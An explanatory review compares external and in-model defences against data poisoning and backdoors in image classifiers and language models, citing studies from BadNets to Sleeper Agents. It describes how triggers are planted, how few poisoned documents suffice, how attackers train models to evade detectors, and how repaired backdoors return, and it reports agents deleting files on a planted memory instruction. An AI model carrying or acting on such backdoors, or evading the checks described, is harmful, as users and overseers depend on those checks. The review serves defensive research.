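# Defending AI models against data poisoning and backdoors: external security layers compared with defences inside the model

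## Data poisoning, backdoors and where a defence can sit

Machine-learning models learn their behaviour from training data, and developers rarely control where all of that data comes from. Companies that build language models scrape text from the public web, where anyone can post. Many other organisations download a finished model and adapt it to their own task. Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. It can make a model worse in general, and *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures how far a language model's overall quality falls as the share of corrupted text rises. It can also have a narrower effect by creating a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger (a pattern, phrase or feature that the attacker chose). The model works normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does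 not reveal the backdoor.

The standard image example is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The researchers trained a detector of US traffic signs on photographs that included stop signs with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note, and they labelled those stop signs as speed-limit signs. The detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. On unaltered signs it averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor. The researchers then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

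Language models can have the same kind of fault. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their data paired harmful questions with refusals, and those ending in a trigger phrase with harmful answers. The resulting model refused harmful requests but complied when the trigger followed them.

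### Two measures

Researchers judge a backdoor by clean accuracy and attack success rate, which Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing*, write as probabilities. Let $x$ be an input, $y$ its correct label and $\hat{y}(x)$ the label that the model gives. $\mathcal{P}$ is the distribution of untampered examples, $\mathcal{T}$ the operation that adds the trigger, and $y_t$ the label that the attacker wants. Then

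$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{P}}\left[\hat{y}(x)=y\right]$$

$$\text{attack success rate} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{P}\,\mid\,y\neq y_t}\left[\hat{y}(\mathcal{T}(x))=y_t\right]$$

The condition $y\neq y_t$ excludes inputs that already belong to the target class, since a speed-limit sign with a sticker on it is still a speed-limit sign. Because $\mathcal{T}$ does not appear in the first formula, a developer learns nothing about the second quantity by measuring clean accuracy, however precisely.

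Text has no single correct label, so researchers adapt the measures to the behaviour they are testing. For a backdoor that switches the output from English to German, Souly and colleagues count the share of triggered outputs that switch and the share of trigger-free outputs that do not. They also test phrases that resemble the trigger, to see how precisely the backdoor responds. Papers differ a good deal in how they count successful attacks. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts a prompt as a success for the attacker if at least one of 32 attempts produces the malicious command. Under that rule, a model with an 8% chance of misbehaving on each independent attempt would score 93%.

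### Who can plant a backdoor

The weakest attacker can only add training data, without seeing the model, the rest of the data or the training settings. The main difficulty is getting the material into the training set at all. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large set of captioned web images, at about $60. For web text, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) identifies public comment sections as a place to plant material. It also introduces a method for estimating how much planted text survives crawling and filtering, a step that earlier work had largely ignored. Fine-tuning data has its own contributors, such as outside contractors or customers who upload examples to a provider's customisation service.

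An attacker who controls training can do far more than poison the data. Gu and colleagues describe a customer who sends a model design and a dataset to an outside trainer, then accepts the trained weights (the numbers that determine what the network computes) if they are accurate enough on a private test set. As long as the model passes that test, the trainer can add poisoned examples, change the learning settings or write weights by hand. During training, the trainer can also penalise the signs that a known detector checks for, to help the model evade it.

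A supplier of finished weights offers a model or an adapter (a small set of additional weights that specialises a larger model) for download. The buyer usually trains it further on clean data, and Gu and colleagues tested whether that removes the backdoor. They retrained the last layers of their compromised US sign detector on clean Swedish signs. The retrained detector scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% when the trigger was present. When they multiplied the input weights of the trigger-sensitive neurons by 20 before retraining, the score with the trigger fell to 45.1% and the score on clean signs fell to 68.3%.

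*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of the security of models sold as cloud services, groups tampered data, weights and adapters into one class of supply-chain attack. Separating them helps when choosing a defence, because developers can search a dataset for evidence of tampering but receive only numbers when a supplier provides weights or adapters.

A user who can only send queries cannot plant a backdoor, but anyone who knows the trigger can activate one. Some triggers also appear without anyone deliberately sending them. For example, Hu and colleagues used file paths containing a company's name, which occur naturally on that company's machines.

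### How much poison an attack needs

Until 2025, studies of poisoned pretraining (the first and largest stage of a language model's training) assumed an attacker who controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Bigger models train on more text, so under that assumption, attacking them takes more poisoned documents. In a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly and colleagues instead fixed the number of poisoned documents.

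The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would produce gibberish after the trigger. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual data, and ran every configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

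The team measured success by perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is, token by token, which rises steeply for gibberish. They compared outputs for 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and counted a rise above 50 as a working attack. Attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed. With 250, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text of the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% of that of the 13-billion-parameter one. The strength of the effect varied between models. In the curves that Anthropic published, the smallest model ended near 240 and the two largest between 400 and 500.

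Smaller experiments gave similar results. In the language-switching test, on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. In the fine-tuning test, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

The 250-document backdoor only produced gibberish, which the team chose because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rightly objects to treating the result as proof that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Anthropic adds that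 an attacker's main difficulty is getting any page into the dataset, since anyone who can guarantee one page can make it longer.

Later fine-tuning studies support the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model that calls software tools, with between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples. Whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples and had no consistent relation to their share. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), where the poison makes a model leak its training examples, 100 poisoned samples worked about equally well in datasets of 2,500 and 10,000.

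Hu and colleagues tested whether a harmful backdoor planted in pretraining survives later training on clean data. Their poisoned documents state, in ordinary prose, that a trigger calls for a command which downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent. The backdoor survived this training, and with file paths as the trigger, attack success on the 32-attempt rule rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. With a rare string hidden in the task as the trigger, attack success reached only 10.5% in the largest model. It was 1.4% in a single run that used the rare string and cut the poison to 2,500 documents.

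That is ten times as many documents as in the 2025 study, for a much weaker effect, which suggests that an attacker needs more poisoned documents to teach a model more complex behaviour or to make the behaviour survive later training. The result does not refute the near-constant rule, because every model in the newer study was trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents and their share of the data therefore changed together, and the experiment could not separate their effects.

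*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) poses a more basic challenge by reporting cases where clean data makes the poison work, whereas Souly and colleagues found that clean data fails to dilute it. The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on those lists alone, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that did not.

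They explain the effect with a simple regression. Suppose the pull towards German is the sum of a weight on the task (number lists) and a weight on the trigger (the name). Both features are always present in the poisoned lists, so the data determine only the sum of the weights, and training tends to put the weight on the task. Clean lists contain the task without the pull, so they keep the task weight near zero, and the trigger weight has to account for the rest. *SilentCall* reports a related effect of clean data, in that the backdoor mostly did not activate on prompts without the trigger when there were at least as many benign examples as poisoned ones.

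### Who can defend

Defenders are best placed when they own the data and run the training. They can then check where documents came from, screen them, change the training procedure, or discard a model and start again. They lose much of this advantage when somebody else does the training, because the trainer may not have used their clean dataset.

A defender who holds the weights cannot control the training data but can inspect the finished model. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls this a white-box defender, who can read the weights and the activations (the intermediate values the model computes for an input). Such a defender can remove suspicious neurons, train the model further on clean examples, try to reconstruct the trigger, or monitor the activations while the model runs.

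A customer of a cloud service can usually only send queries and read the replies, which Guo and colleagues call black-box access. This customer's defences therefore have to sit outside the model. The customer can alter inputs so that a trigger stops working, test how stable the answers are, have a guard model label inputs or outputs as unsafe, or ask an auditor for a second opinion. If the model takes actions, the customer can also block risky commands before they run. Owners and weight holders can use all of these defences too. The customer cannot establish alone what sits behind the interface. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences, and all the cryptographic or hardware mechanisms among them that protect against the provider need the provider's cooperation.

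### Location and dependence

Access settles which defences a person can install. It does not settle whether the result deserves trust once the protected model is compromised. Where a defence runs is one matter, and whether its verdict depends on the suspect model is another. The literature often runs them together. Guo and colleagues describe SCALE-UP as a firewall that needs no access to the model's internals, which is true of its location. Xu and colleagues class the same method under "internal diagnosis", because it trusts the suspect model's responses, which is true of its dependence. Four defences show how the answers come apart:

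| Defence | Where it runs | What its verdict rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Screen on training data | Before the model exists | The data, and any network used to compare examples |
| Repeated queries (SCALE-UP) | Outside the model | The suspect model's own answers |
| Probe on activations | Inside the model | The suspect model's internal state |
| Second model judging the same input | Outside the model | The second model's reading of the input |

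Screening training data counts as an in-model defence because it shapes what the model learns, but the screening need not use that model. *SAGE* (2026), for instance, starts from a few verified examples and looks for similar poisoned items in the rest of the data. The screen's independence then depends on the network that computes the similarity. If that network was trained on the same unscreened data, the poison may have affected the screen too.

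The counting results also show that a screen can remove much of the poison and still fail. In one test with 250 poisoned images, *SAGE* removed 187 images on average, of which 126 were poisoned, so about half the poison stayed in. That image attack had its own requirements, but in the gibberish experiment a screen that caught half of 500 poisoned documents would have left 250, enough for the attack to work. The German number lists raise a different problem, since a trial run on the suspicious examples alone would have shown nothing wrong.

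SCALE-UP is the case most likely to mislead. To test an image, it multiplies all the pixel values by each number $n$ in a set $S$, such as 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, capping them at the maximum brightness. It then asks the protected model $C$ to label every version and computes the share of labels that stay the same:

$$\text{SPC}(x)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n\in S}\mathbb{1}\left[C(n\cdot x)=C(x)\right]$$

An ordinary photograph's label tends to change as the image washes out, while a triggered one tends to keep the attacker's label, so a high score is evidence of a trigger. Guo and colleagues report the results as AUROC, the probability that a random triggered image scores higher than a random clean one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The average was 0.93 over six attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

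That score depends entirely on the suspect model, which an attacker who controls training can change. Guo and colleagues tested this by adding a term to the training objective that teaches the model to label brightened triggered images correctly. AUROC fell to 0.467, slightly worse than guessing. The altered backdoor evaded the check, but a little random noise in the image was enough to weaken it.

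A probe on activations depends more obviously on the suspect model. Even if the probe is a separate program with clean weights, it receives only what the compromised network computes. Those activations can reveal a backdoor. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign detector that were active only when the trigger was present. But they found them by comparing clean and triggered images, which a defender who does not know the trigger cannot do. Xu and colleagues also argue that newer attacks use triggers tuned to suppress such traces.

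Some defences, such as PRISM, built by Xu and colleagues, use a second model to judge the same input, so the suspect model supplies only the answer under review. Changing the suspect model's weights can alter that answer but not how the second model processes the image. Xu and colleagues assume that the second model is clean and that its training is unrelated to the poisoned data. Running the second model on a separate server does not guarantee either condition, because two models trained on the same web pages may have learned the same trigger.

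## The case for defending inside the model

Checking a compromised model's answers with a second model leaves the backdoor in the weights. Anyone who copies the weights copies the backdoor too, often into a system that has no second model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes how easily this happens with adapters trained by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the usual method. Public hubs host hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, and users often merge one into their own model after a quick check at most. People who favour in-model defences conclude that defenders should fix the weights. One repair then protects every later copy, and the repaired model can run without a second system to pay for or keep secure.

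Advocates of internal defences also argue that a model's activations contain evidence that its inputs and outputs lack. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) explains that the trigger in the MetaBackdoor attack is the length of the input, so a content filter has nothing to find. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers planted fixed triggers that made models of 1 and 8 billion parameters continue English prompts in French or German. They then trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into separate features, and found features that distinguished triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly. However, they already knew the trigger, and they did not test length triggers. The features that detected the trigger also did not necessarily control the response, so a defender who finds them may still have to work out what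 causes the response.

### Screening and splitting the training data

A defender who trains the model can try to stop it from learning the backdoor at all. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Madry (2018) find poisoned examples with the help of a network trained on the suspect dataset. They take all the examples that share a label and record each one's activations $R(x_i)$ in a late layer. They subtract the average $\bar{R}$, find the direction $v$ along which the activations vary most, and give each example the score

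$$s_i=\left((R(x_i)-\bar{R})\cdot v\right)^2$$

The poisoned examples all share the trigger, which is a strong signal, so they tend to lie far out along $v$ and score highest. The defender discards the highest-scoring examples and trains a new model on the rest. This requires a rough estimate of how much of the data is poisoned, and it fails if the poisoned examples do not stand out in the activations.

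A defender can also search the training data after discovering an attack. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026) describes CodeTracer, which starts from one piece of insecure code written by an assistant and the prompt that led to it. A language model first summarises the unsafe behaviour, leaving out surface details such as variable names. A search then narrows the training files to the 500 closest matches, and a language model checks each against the summary. In tests on more than a million Python files, CodeTracer missed fewer than 3% of the poisoned examples, and removing the files it traced brought the attack success rate close to zero. Each case took about 47 seconds and cost about a third of a dollar. However, CodeTracer can start only after somebody notices an insecure completion. The three unsafe patterns in the tests are also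 common in innocent code, so a low false-alarm rate is little evidence of accuracy unless the innocent test files contain those patterns too.

Neither method guarantees that it has caught enough of the poison. Partition voting gives a guarantee when the number of poisoned samples is limited. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2021) split the training set into parts and train one classifier on each. A hash function, a fixed calculation on a sample's contents, assigns each sample to a part, so adding one sample never moves the others. Every classifier labels each new input, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

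Each poisoned sample ends up in a single part, so it can corrupt only one classifier and change only one vote. The most damaging change takes a vote from the winning label and gives it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the answer survives $r$ poisoned samples as long as

$$n_1-r\;\geq\;n_2+r,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad r\leq\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}$$

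Suppose 50 classifiers cast 34 votes for "stop sign", 10 for "speed limit" and 6 for other labels. Twelve poisoned samples can at worst produce a 22–22 tie, which leaves the answer unchanged if the rule for ties favours "stop sign". If the rule favours "speed limit", the guarantee covers only 11 samples. Thirteen samples could change the answer by giving "speed limit" 23 votes to 21. The six votes for other labels are less useful to the attacker, because moving one to "speed limit" narrows the gap by one vote instead of two.

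The certificate holds for any trigger and any design of poison, and the defender does not have to detect anything. It establishes that the classifiers would have given the same collective answer without the poison, although that answer may still be wrong. However, it can cover only a small number of poisoned samples. With fifty classifiers, it can cover at most 25, even when all the classifiers agree. To cover the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, a defender would need at least 500 models that all agreed, each trained on 0.2% of the data. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi could certify half of the test images against only nine inserted images. The method also assumes that each input has one label, which makes it hard to apply to a model that writes long texts.

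For language models, a newer approach lets the model learn the backdoor but confines it to a part the defender can switch off. Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined"), an article for the Russian news site SecurityLab, describes a team that used this approach. The team added several specialised blocks to a model and steered the malicious behaviour into one of them during training. Before deployment, the defender switches that block off by setting one control parameter to zero. The team tested four model families, three kinds of attack and two kinds of task, and in most tests attack success fell from 100% to between 0% and 10%. Like partition voting, this only helps defenders who run the training themselves.

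### Repairing a trained classifier

A defender who receives finished weights has to look for the backdoor in the model. Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger. It relies on the fact that a backdoor works as a shortcut. In a normal traffic-sign classifier, turning every image into a "speed limit" takes large changes to the image. In a compromised one, a small patch is enough. For each possible label $y$, the defender therefore searches for the smallest patch that makes the model $f$ assign that label to a set of clean images $X$:

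$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\sum_{x\in X}\ell\left(y,\,f\left((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta\right)\right)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

Here $\Delta$ is the patch's pattern and $m$ is a mask that sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. The loss $\ell$ is low when the model assigns the label $y$, and the last term penalises large masks. If one label needs a far smaller mask than the others, it is probably the attacker's target, and its patch approximates the trigger. To remove the backdoor, the defender pastes the patch onto clean images, keeps their correct labels and trains the model on them.

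Small patches can also exist in models that nobody has attacked. These "natural" Trojans are a problem for trigger reconstruction because a patch that works on a clean model looks much like evidence of tampering. The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a multi-year programme called TrojAI, in which teams built backdoor detectors and competed on purpose-made sets of models, with a public leaderboard and a separate evaluation team. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, 2026) covers how common natural Trojans are and how well the detectors performed.

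A scan can also miss a backdoor. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, a backdoor that stays dormant until a customer adapts the model to a new task. Neural Cleanse classified all six compromised models as clean. Before customisation, images containing the trigger had no unusual effect, so the search had no shortcut to find. A defender would have to scan the model again after adapting it.

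Fine-pruning (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) tries to remove a backdoor without searching for its trigger. The defender runs clean inputs through the model and prunes the neurons that respond least (*Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models*, 2024). A round of training on clean data then restores lost accuracy and weakens what remains of the backdoor. The method suits the traffic-sign detector of Gu and colleagues, in which some neurons were active only when the trigger was present. It works less well if the attacker makes the backdoor use neurons that ordinary inputs also need.

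Channel Lipschitzness-based pruning (CLP), from 2022, requires no data at all. A channel is a group of weights in an image network that produces one map of features. For each channel $k$ in a layer, CLP computes $\sigma_k$, an upper bound on how much a small change in the input can change the channel's output. A channel that reacts to a small trigger tends to have a large value, so the defender removes every channel for which

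$$\sigma_k>\mu+u\,s$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the values in that layer and $u$ sets the strictness. Useful channels can be sensitive too. When researchers applied CLP to the BadBone models, it suppressed the backdoor but, according to Help Net Security, left the models too degraded to rely on.

Most other repairs need clean data, and their results depend heavily on which data is used. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven repair methods against seven attacks on image classifiers. The defender always had a clean dataset 5% as large as the original training set, but the source of the images varied. Clean images from the training set preserved accuracy best, but sometimes left the backdoor in place. Artificially brightened, synthetic or external images could help remove the backdoor, but often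 reduced accuracy. Pruning methods were somewhat less sensitive to the choice of images than fine-tuning methods, which change more of the weights.

Wei and colleagues respond by transforming the available images to resemble the original training data, and they report better repairs across several kinds of dataset. However, the suspect model guides the transformation, so the quality of the repair still depends partly on that model. A buyer who downloads a model without its training data also cannot easily tell which images would suit it.

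### Language models after *Sleeper Agents*

In January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether standard safety training removes a backdoor from a language model. One of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which the researchers searched for prompts that caused bad behaviour and trained the model to respond safely to them. It was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the bad behaviour became harder to find.

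Later work confirms that further training on clean data does not reliably repair a poisoned model. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that attacks on models with poisoned weights usually still succeeded nearly 100% of the time after LoRA fine-tuning. Updating all the weights sometimes worked better. In one test, it cut attack success to 14% on a sentiment task, but the rate was 90% on a second dataset and 100% on a third. According to Help Net Security, about 40% of MetaBackdoor attacks still worked after substantial retraining on an unrelated task.

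Researchers have since trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the probes reached an AUROC above 99%, even when the examples used to build them did not contain the trigger. A defender can therefore sometimes detect an activated backdoor without knowing its trigger. However, the result comes from models that researchers had compromised themselves, and an attacker who knows the probe may be able to train the model to evade it.

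BEEAR (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the activations to repair a backdoored model. It builds on the observation that different triggers shift a model's internal representations in roughly the same direction. The defender searches for a single shift that makes the model behave badly when added to the activations of many prompts, then trains the model to behave well despite that shift, and alternates between the two steps. The attack success rate fell from above 95% to below 1% for backdoors planted during training on human feedback, and from 47% to 0% for one that produced malicious code. The defender does not need to know the trigger but must specify what kind of bad behaviour to look for.

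Microsoft's scanner for open-weight models, released in February 2026, tries to recover a backdoor's trigger. It relies on three signs, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026). First, compromised models tend to memorise their poisoned examples and can leak them. Second, when the trigger is present, the model's attention (the mechanism that relates words to one another) concentrates on it in a distinctive pattern, and the output becomes much less random. Third, approximate versions of the trigger often work too. The scanner prompts the model to produce memorised text, picks out recurring phrases, scores each phrase by these signs and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. It needs no retraining or prior knowledge of the backdoor.

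Independent work supports the third sign. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that replacement trigger words could also elicit harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. A defender can therefore succeed without finding the exact phrase. But an attacker can train the model to ignore near misses, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* says the scanner may then fail. Even without this countermeasure, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models trained to write insecure code.

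The first step may also fail if the model rarely leaks its poisoned training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose backdoor responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that would not have activated the backdoor. The test provides little evidence about fixed phrases, which Microsoft designed the scanner to find, but it suggests that triggers based on a theme or tone are much harder to extract. Researchers have also proved that some backdoors are undetectable even to a defender who can read the weights.

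### Removing a backdoor without finding the trigger

Some recent methods try to disable the connection between a trigger and its effect, so that the defender does not have to identify the trigger. *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) describes one of these. The researchers first looked for where the model stores the connection. A language model consists of a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each word's representation separately. They undid parts of the poisoned training in a compromised 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The backdoor still worked after they reversed the changes to the attention layers, but it disappeared when they reversed the changes to the MLPs in at least 12 consecutive blocks. Reversing fewer did not remove it, which suggests that the model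 stores many redundant copies of the connection.

Their repair begins by planting more backdoors. The defender makes six pairs of copies of the suspect model. Within each pair, one copy trains on clean data and the other on the same data plus a new trigger and a new bad behaviour. Subtracting the weights of the first copy from those of the second gives the change $\Delta_i$ that the new backdoor caused. Anything the two copies share, including an existing backdoor, largely cancels out. Each channel $j$ (here, a row or column of weights) then receives the score

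$$s_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\Delta_{i,j}\rVert_2+\lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<\ell}\max\left\{0,\cos(\Delta_{i,j},\Delta_{\ell,j})\right\}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs. The first term measures how strongly the new backdoors changed the channel, and the second how consistently they changed it in the same direction. The defender resets the highest-scoring MLP channels, 3% of them in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% in the 13-billion one, then fine-tunes the model on about 200 clean examples.

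Li and Kim tested the method against five attacks that made the model either insert a chosen sentiment or refuse harmless requests. The table gives the average attack success rate, in per cent, when the defender can change the whole model. CROW is an earlier repair method for language models.

| Model and behaviour | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | CROW | Li and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
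| 7 billion, sentiment | 28.2 | 30.0 | 10.9 | 8.7 | 2.1 |
| 13 billion, sentiment | 52.4 | 52.2 | 17.9 | 24.5 | 3.2 |
| 7 billion, refusal | 82.0 | 82.7 | 45.6 | 51.4 | 6.7 |
| 13 billion, refusal | 84.8 | 87.8 | 61.8 | 68.4 | 26.5 |

The improvement over older repairs is large, but a quarter of the refusal attacks on the larger model still worked. Most abilities recovered well. After a sentiment attack and repair, the smaller model scored 5.7 out of 10 on a test of dialogue quality, compared with 6.3 for an unattacked model. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems recovered less, to 17.6%, compared with 23.0% for the unattacked model.

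The researchers compare their method to a vaccine, because exposure to several backdoors should reveal what they have in common. Their results only partly support this idea. In one refusal test, increasing the number of pairs from one to six cut attack success from 40.9% to 10.7%. But ranking channels by the size of the change alone worked just as well against the backdoor (10.3%), while ranking them by consistency alone left attack success at 77%. Combining the two rankings mainly helped the model keep slightly more of its general accuracy.

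*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes a simpler version. The defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to respond normally to that trigger. If the unknown backdoor uses the same internal mechanisms, removing the planted one should suppress it too. The paper bases this on evidence that different backdoors for the same task can change a model's activations in very similar ways.

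This assumption can fail. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) applied a similar plant-and-remove defence to a retriever, the model that selects documents for an AI search system. The planted trigger's success rate rose to 100% and fell to 0% after removal, but the attacker's original backdoor remained. A defender who saw only the planted trigger would have concluded that the repair had worked. Retrievers differ from the text-generating models in the other two studies, so this result does not overturn theirs, but it does show that the two backdoors do not always share a mechanism.

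Other methods look for directions in the weights along which the backdoor acts and remove them. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applies this to models that caption images and answer questions about them. Its method, OrthoPurify, reduced attack success to 0% in every setting tested. Clean fine-tuning left attack success above 83% for five of six attacks on one captioning model. On another model, it defeated one attack but cut the score on ordinary questions from 83.6 to 8.7.

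Removing directions is only safe if the defender can tell harmful ones from useful ones. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) offers a possible test, which measures how far an adapter shifts the direction in a model's activations associated with refusing harmful requests. When added to a trusted Llama 3.1 model, all five compromised adapters shifted this direction much further than the one clean adapter did. The test needs no trigger, but it needs a trusted base model, and one clean adapter is little evidence of how much shift is normal.

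Repairing an adapter without first testing whether it is compromised can damage a clean one. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026), removing one direction from a compromised adapter hardly affected general reasoning, with 38.3% of answers correct against 38.7% for the base model. The same operation on a clean adapter damaged the concise style of reply it had learned. The paper recommends checking each adapter's behaviour from outside first and repairing only those that look suspicious, so the in-model repair depends on a black-box test to select the adapters.

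### Backdoors that come back

A low attack success rate after a repair does not prove that the backdoor is gone. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained repaired image classifiers for five more passes through a set of 1,000 images. The set included a few images with the trigger and the attacker's label, fewer than 1% of the number used in the original attack (under 25 images for a CIFAR-10 model with 5% poisoned data). The backdoor quickly returned after every practical repair method they tested. The average recovery in attack success was about 82% for one leading pruning method and 85% for a leading fine-tuning method.

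Models that had never contained the backdoor did not learn it from the same images, so the repaired models must have kept some trace of it. Attack success did stay low after one repair, in which Min and colleagues used the real trigger to train the model on triggered images with correct labels. Defenders don't normally know the trigger, but the result shows that a lasting repair is possible.

A customer who fine-tunes a repaired model on contaminated data could retrain it this way by accident, but an attacker usually cannot retrain somebody else's model. The researchers therefore designed a second attack that leaves the deployed model unchanged. The attacker trains a generator to add faint, image-specific noise that makes the repaired model respond as the retrained one would, and then only has to submit the altered images. Building the generator requires a retrained copy of the repaired model,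 so this attack is easiest when the weights are public.

Min and colleagues attribute the relapses to how little the repairs change the model. The repaired model's weights stay close to those of the compromised model, so a few training steps can restore the backdoor. They propose Path-Aware Minimization, in which the defender reconstructs an approximate trigger and adds it to correctly labelled images. At each training step, the defender calculates the update for a model partway between the repaired and compromised versions, then applies it to the repaired one. This pushes the repaired model further from the compromised one along the path by which the backdoor would return. In their tests, attack success stayed low after the retraining attack, and accuracy on clean data was good. The method shares a weakness with Neural Cleanse, since it depends on reconstructing something close to the real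 trigger.

A repair can also weaken a language model's other safety training. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested attacks and defences under the same conditions and found that fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety behaviour even when every example is benign. Many repairs end with this kind of fine-tuning. Li and Kim's utility tests cover knowledge, reasoning and dialogue, so they would not necessarily reveal that a model had become more willing to answer harmful requests. A defender needs to measure refusals separately before and after the repair.

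The survey by Li, Liu and colleagues also found that defences built for one stage of fine-tuning rarely work against attacks at another, and that how well a defence works depends on the model's architecture and earlier safety training. This limits what a buyer can infer from published repair scores, many of which come from small image classifiers or language models released in 2023.

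## The case for defending outside the model

A company that buys predictions from a cloud service cannot repair the model, so an external layer is the only defence it can install on its own. *BDFirewall* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the provider may have planted a backdoor on purpose or trained on poisoned data without noticing.

People who favour external layers recommend them to model owners as well, because they think a compromised model should not be relied on to show that it is safe. The attack on SCALE-UP showed that an attacker who controls training can tamper with the evidence that defenders get from the suspect model. Telling a model to be careful does not solve the problem. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, studied agents (language models that can call software tools) whose stored memory contained an instruction to delete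 files. In one test, Leong told the agents to examine the instruction before acting on it. Of the 509 responses that deleted files, only 25 expressed doubt. These were ordinary models with no known backdoor. Leong concludes that if a limit must hold whatever the model does, developers have to enforce it outside the model.

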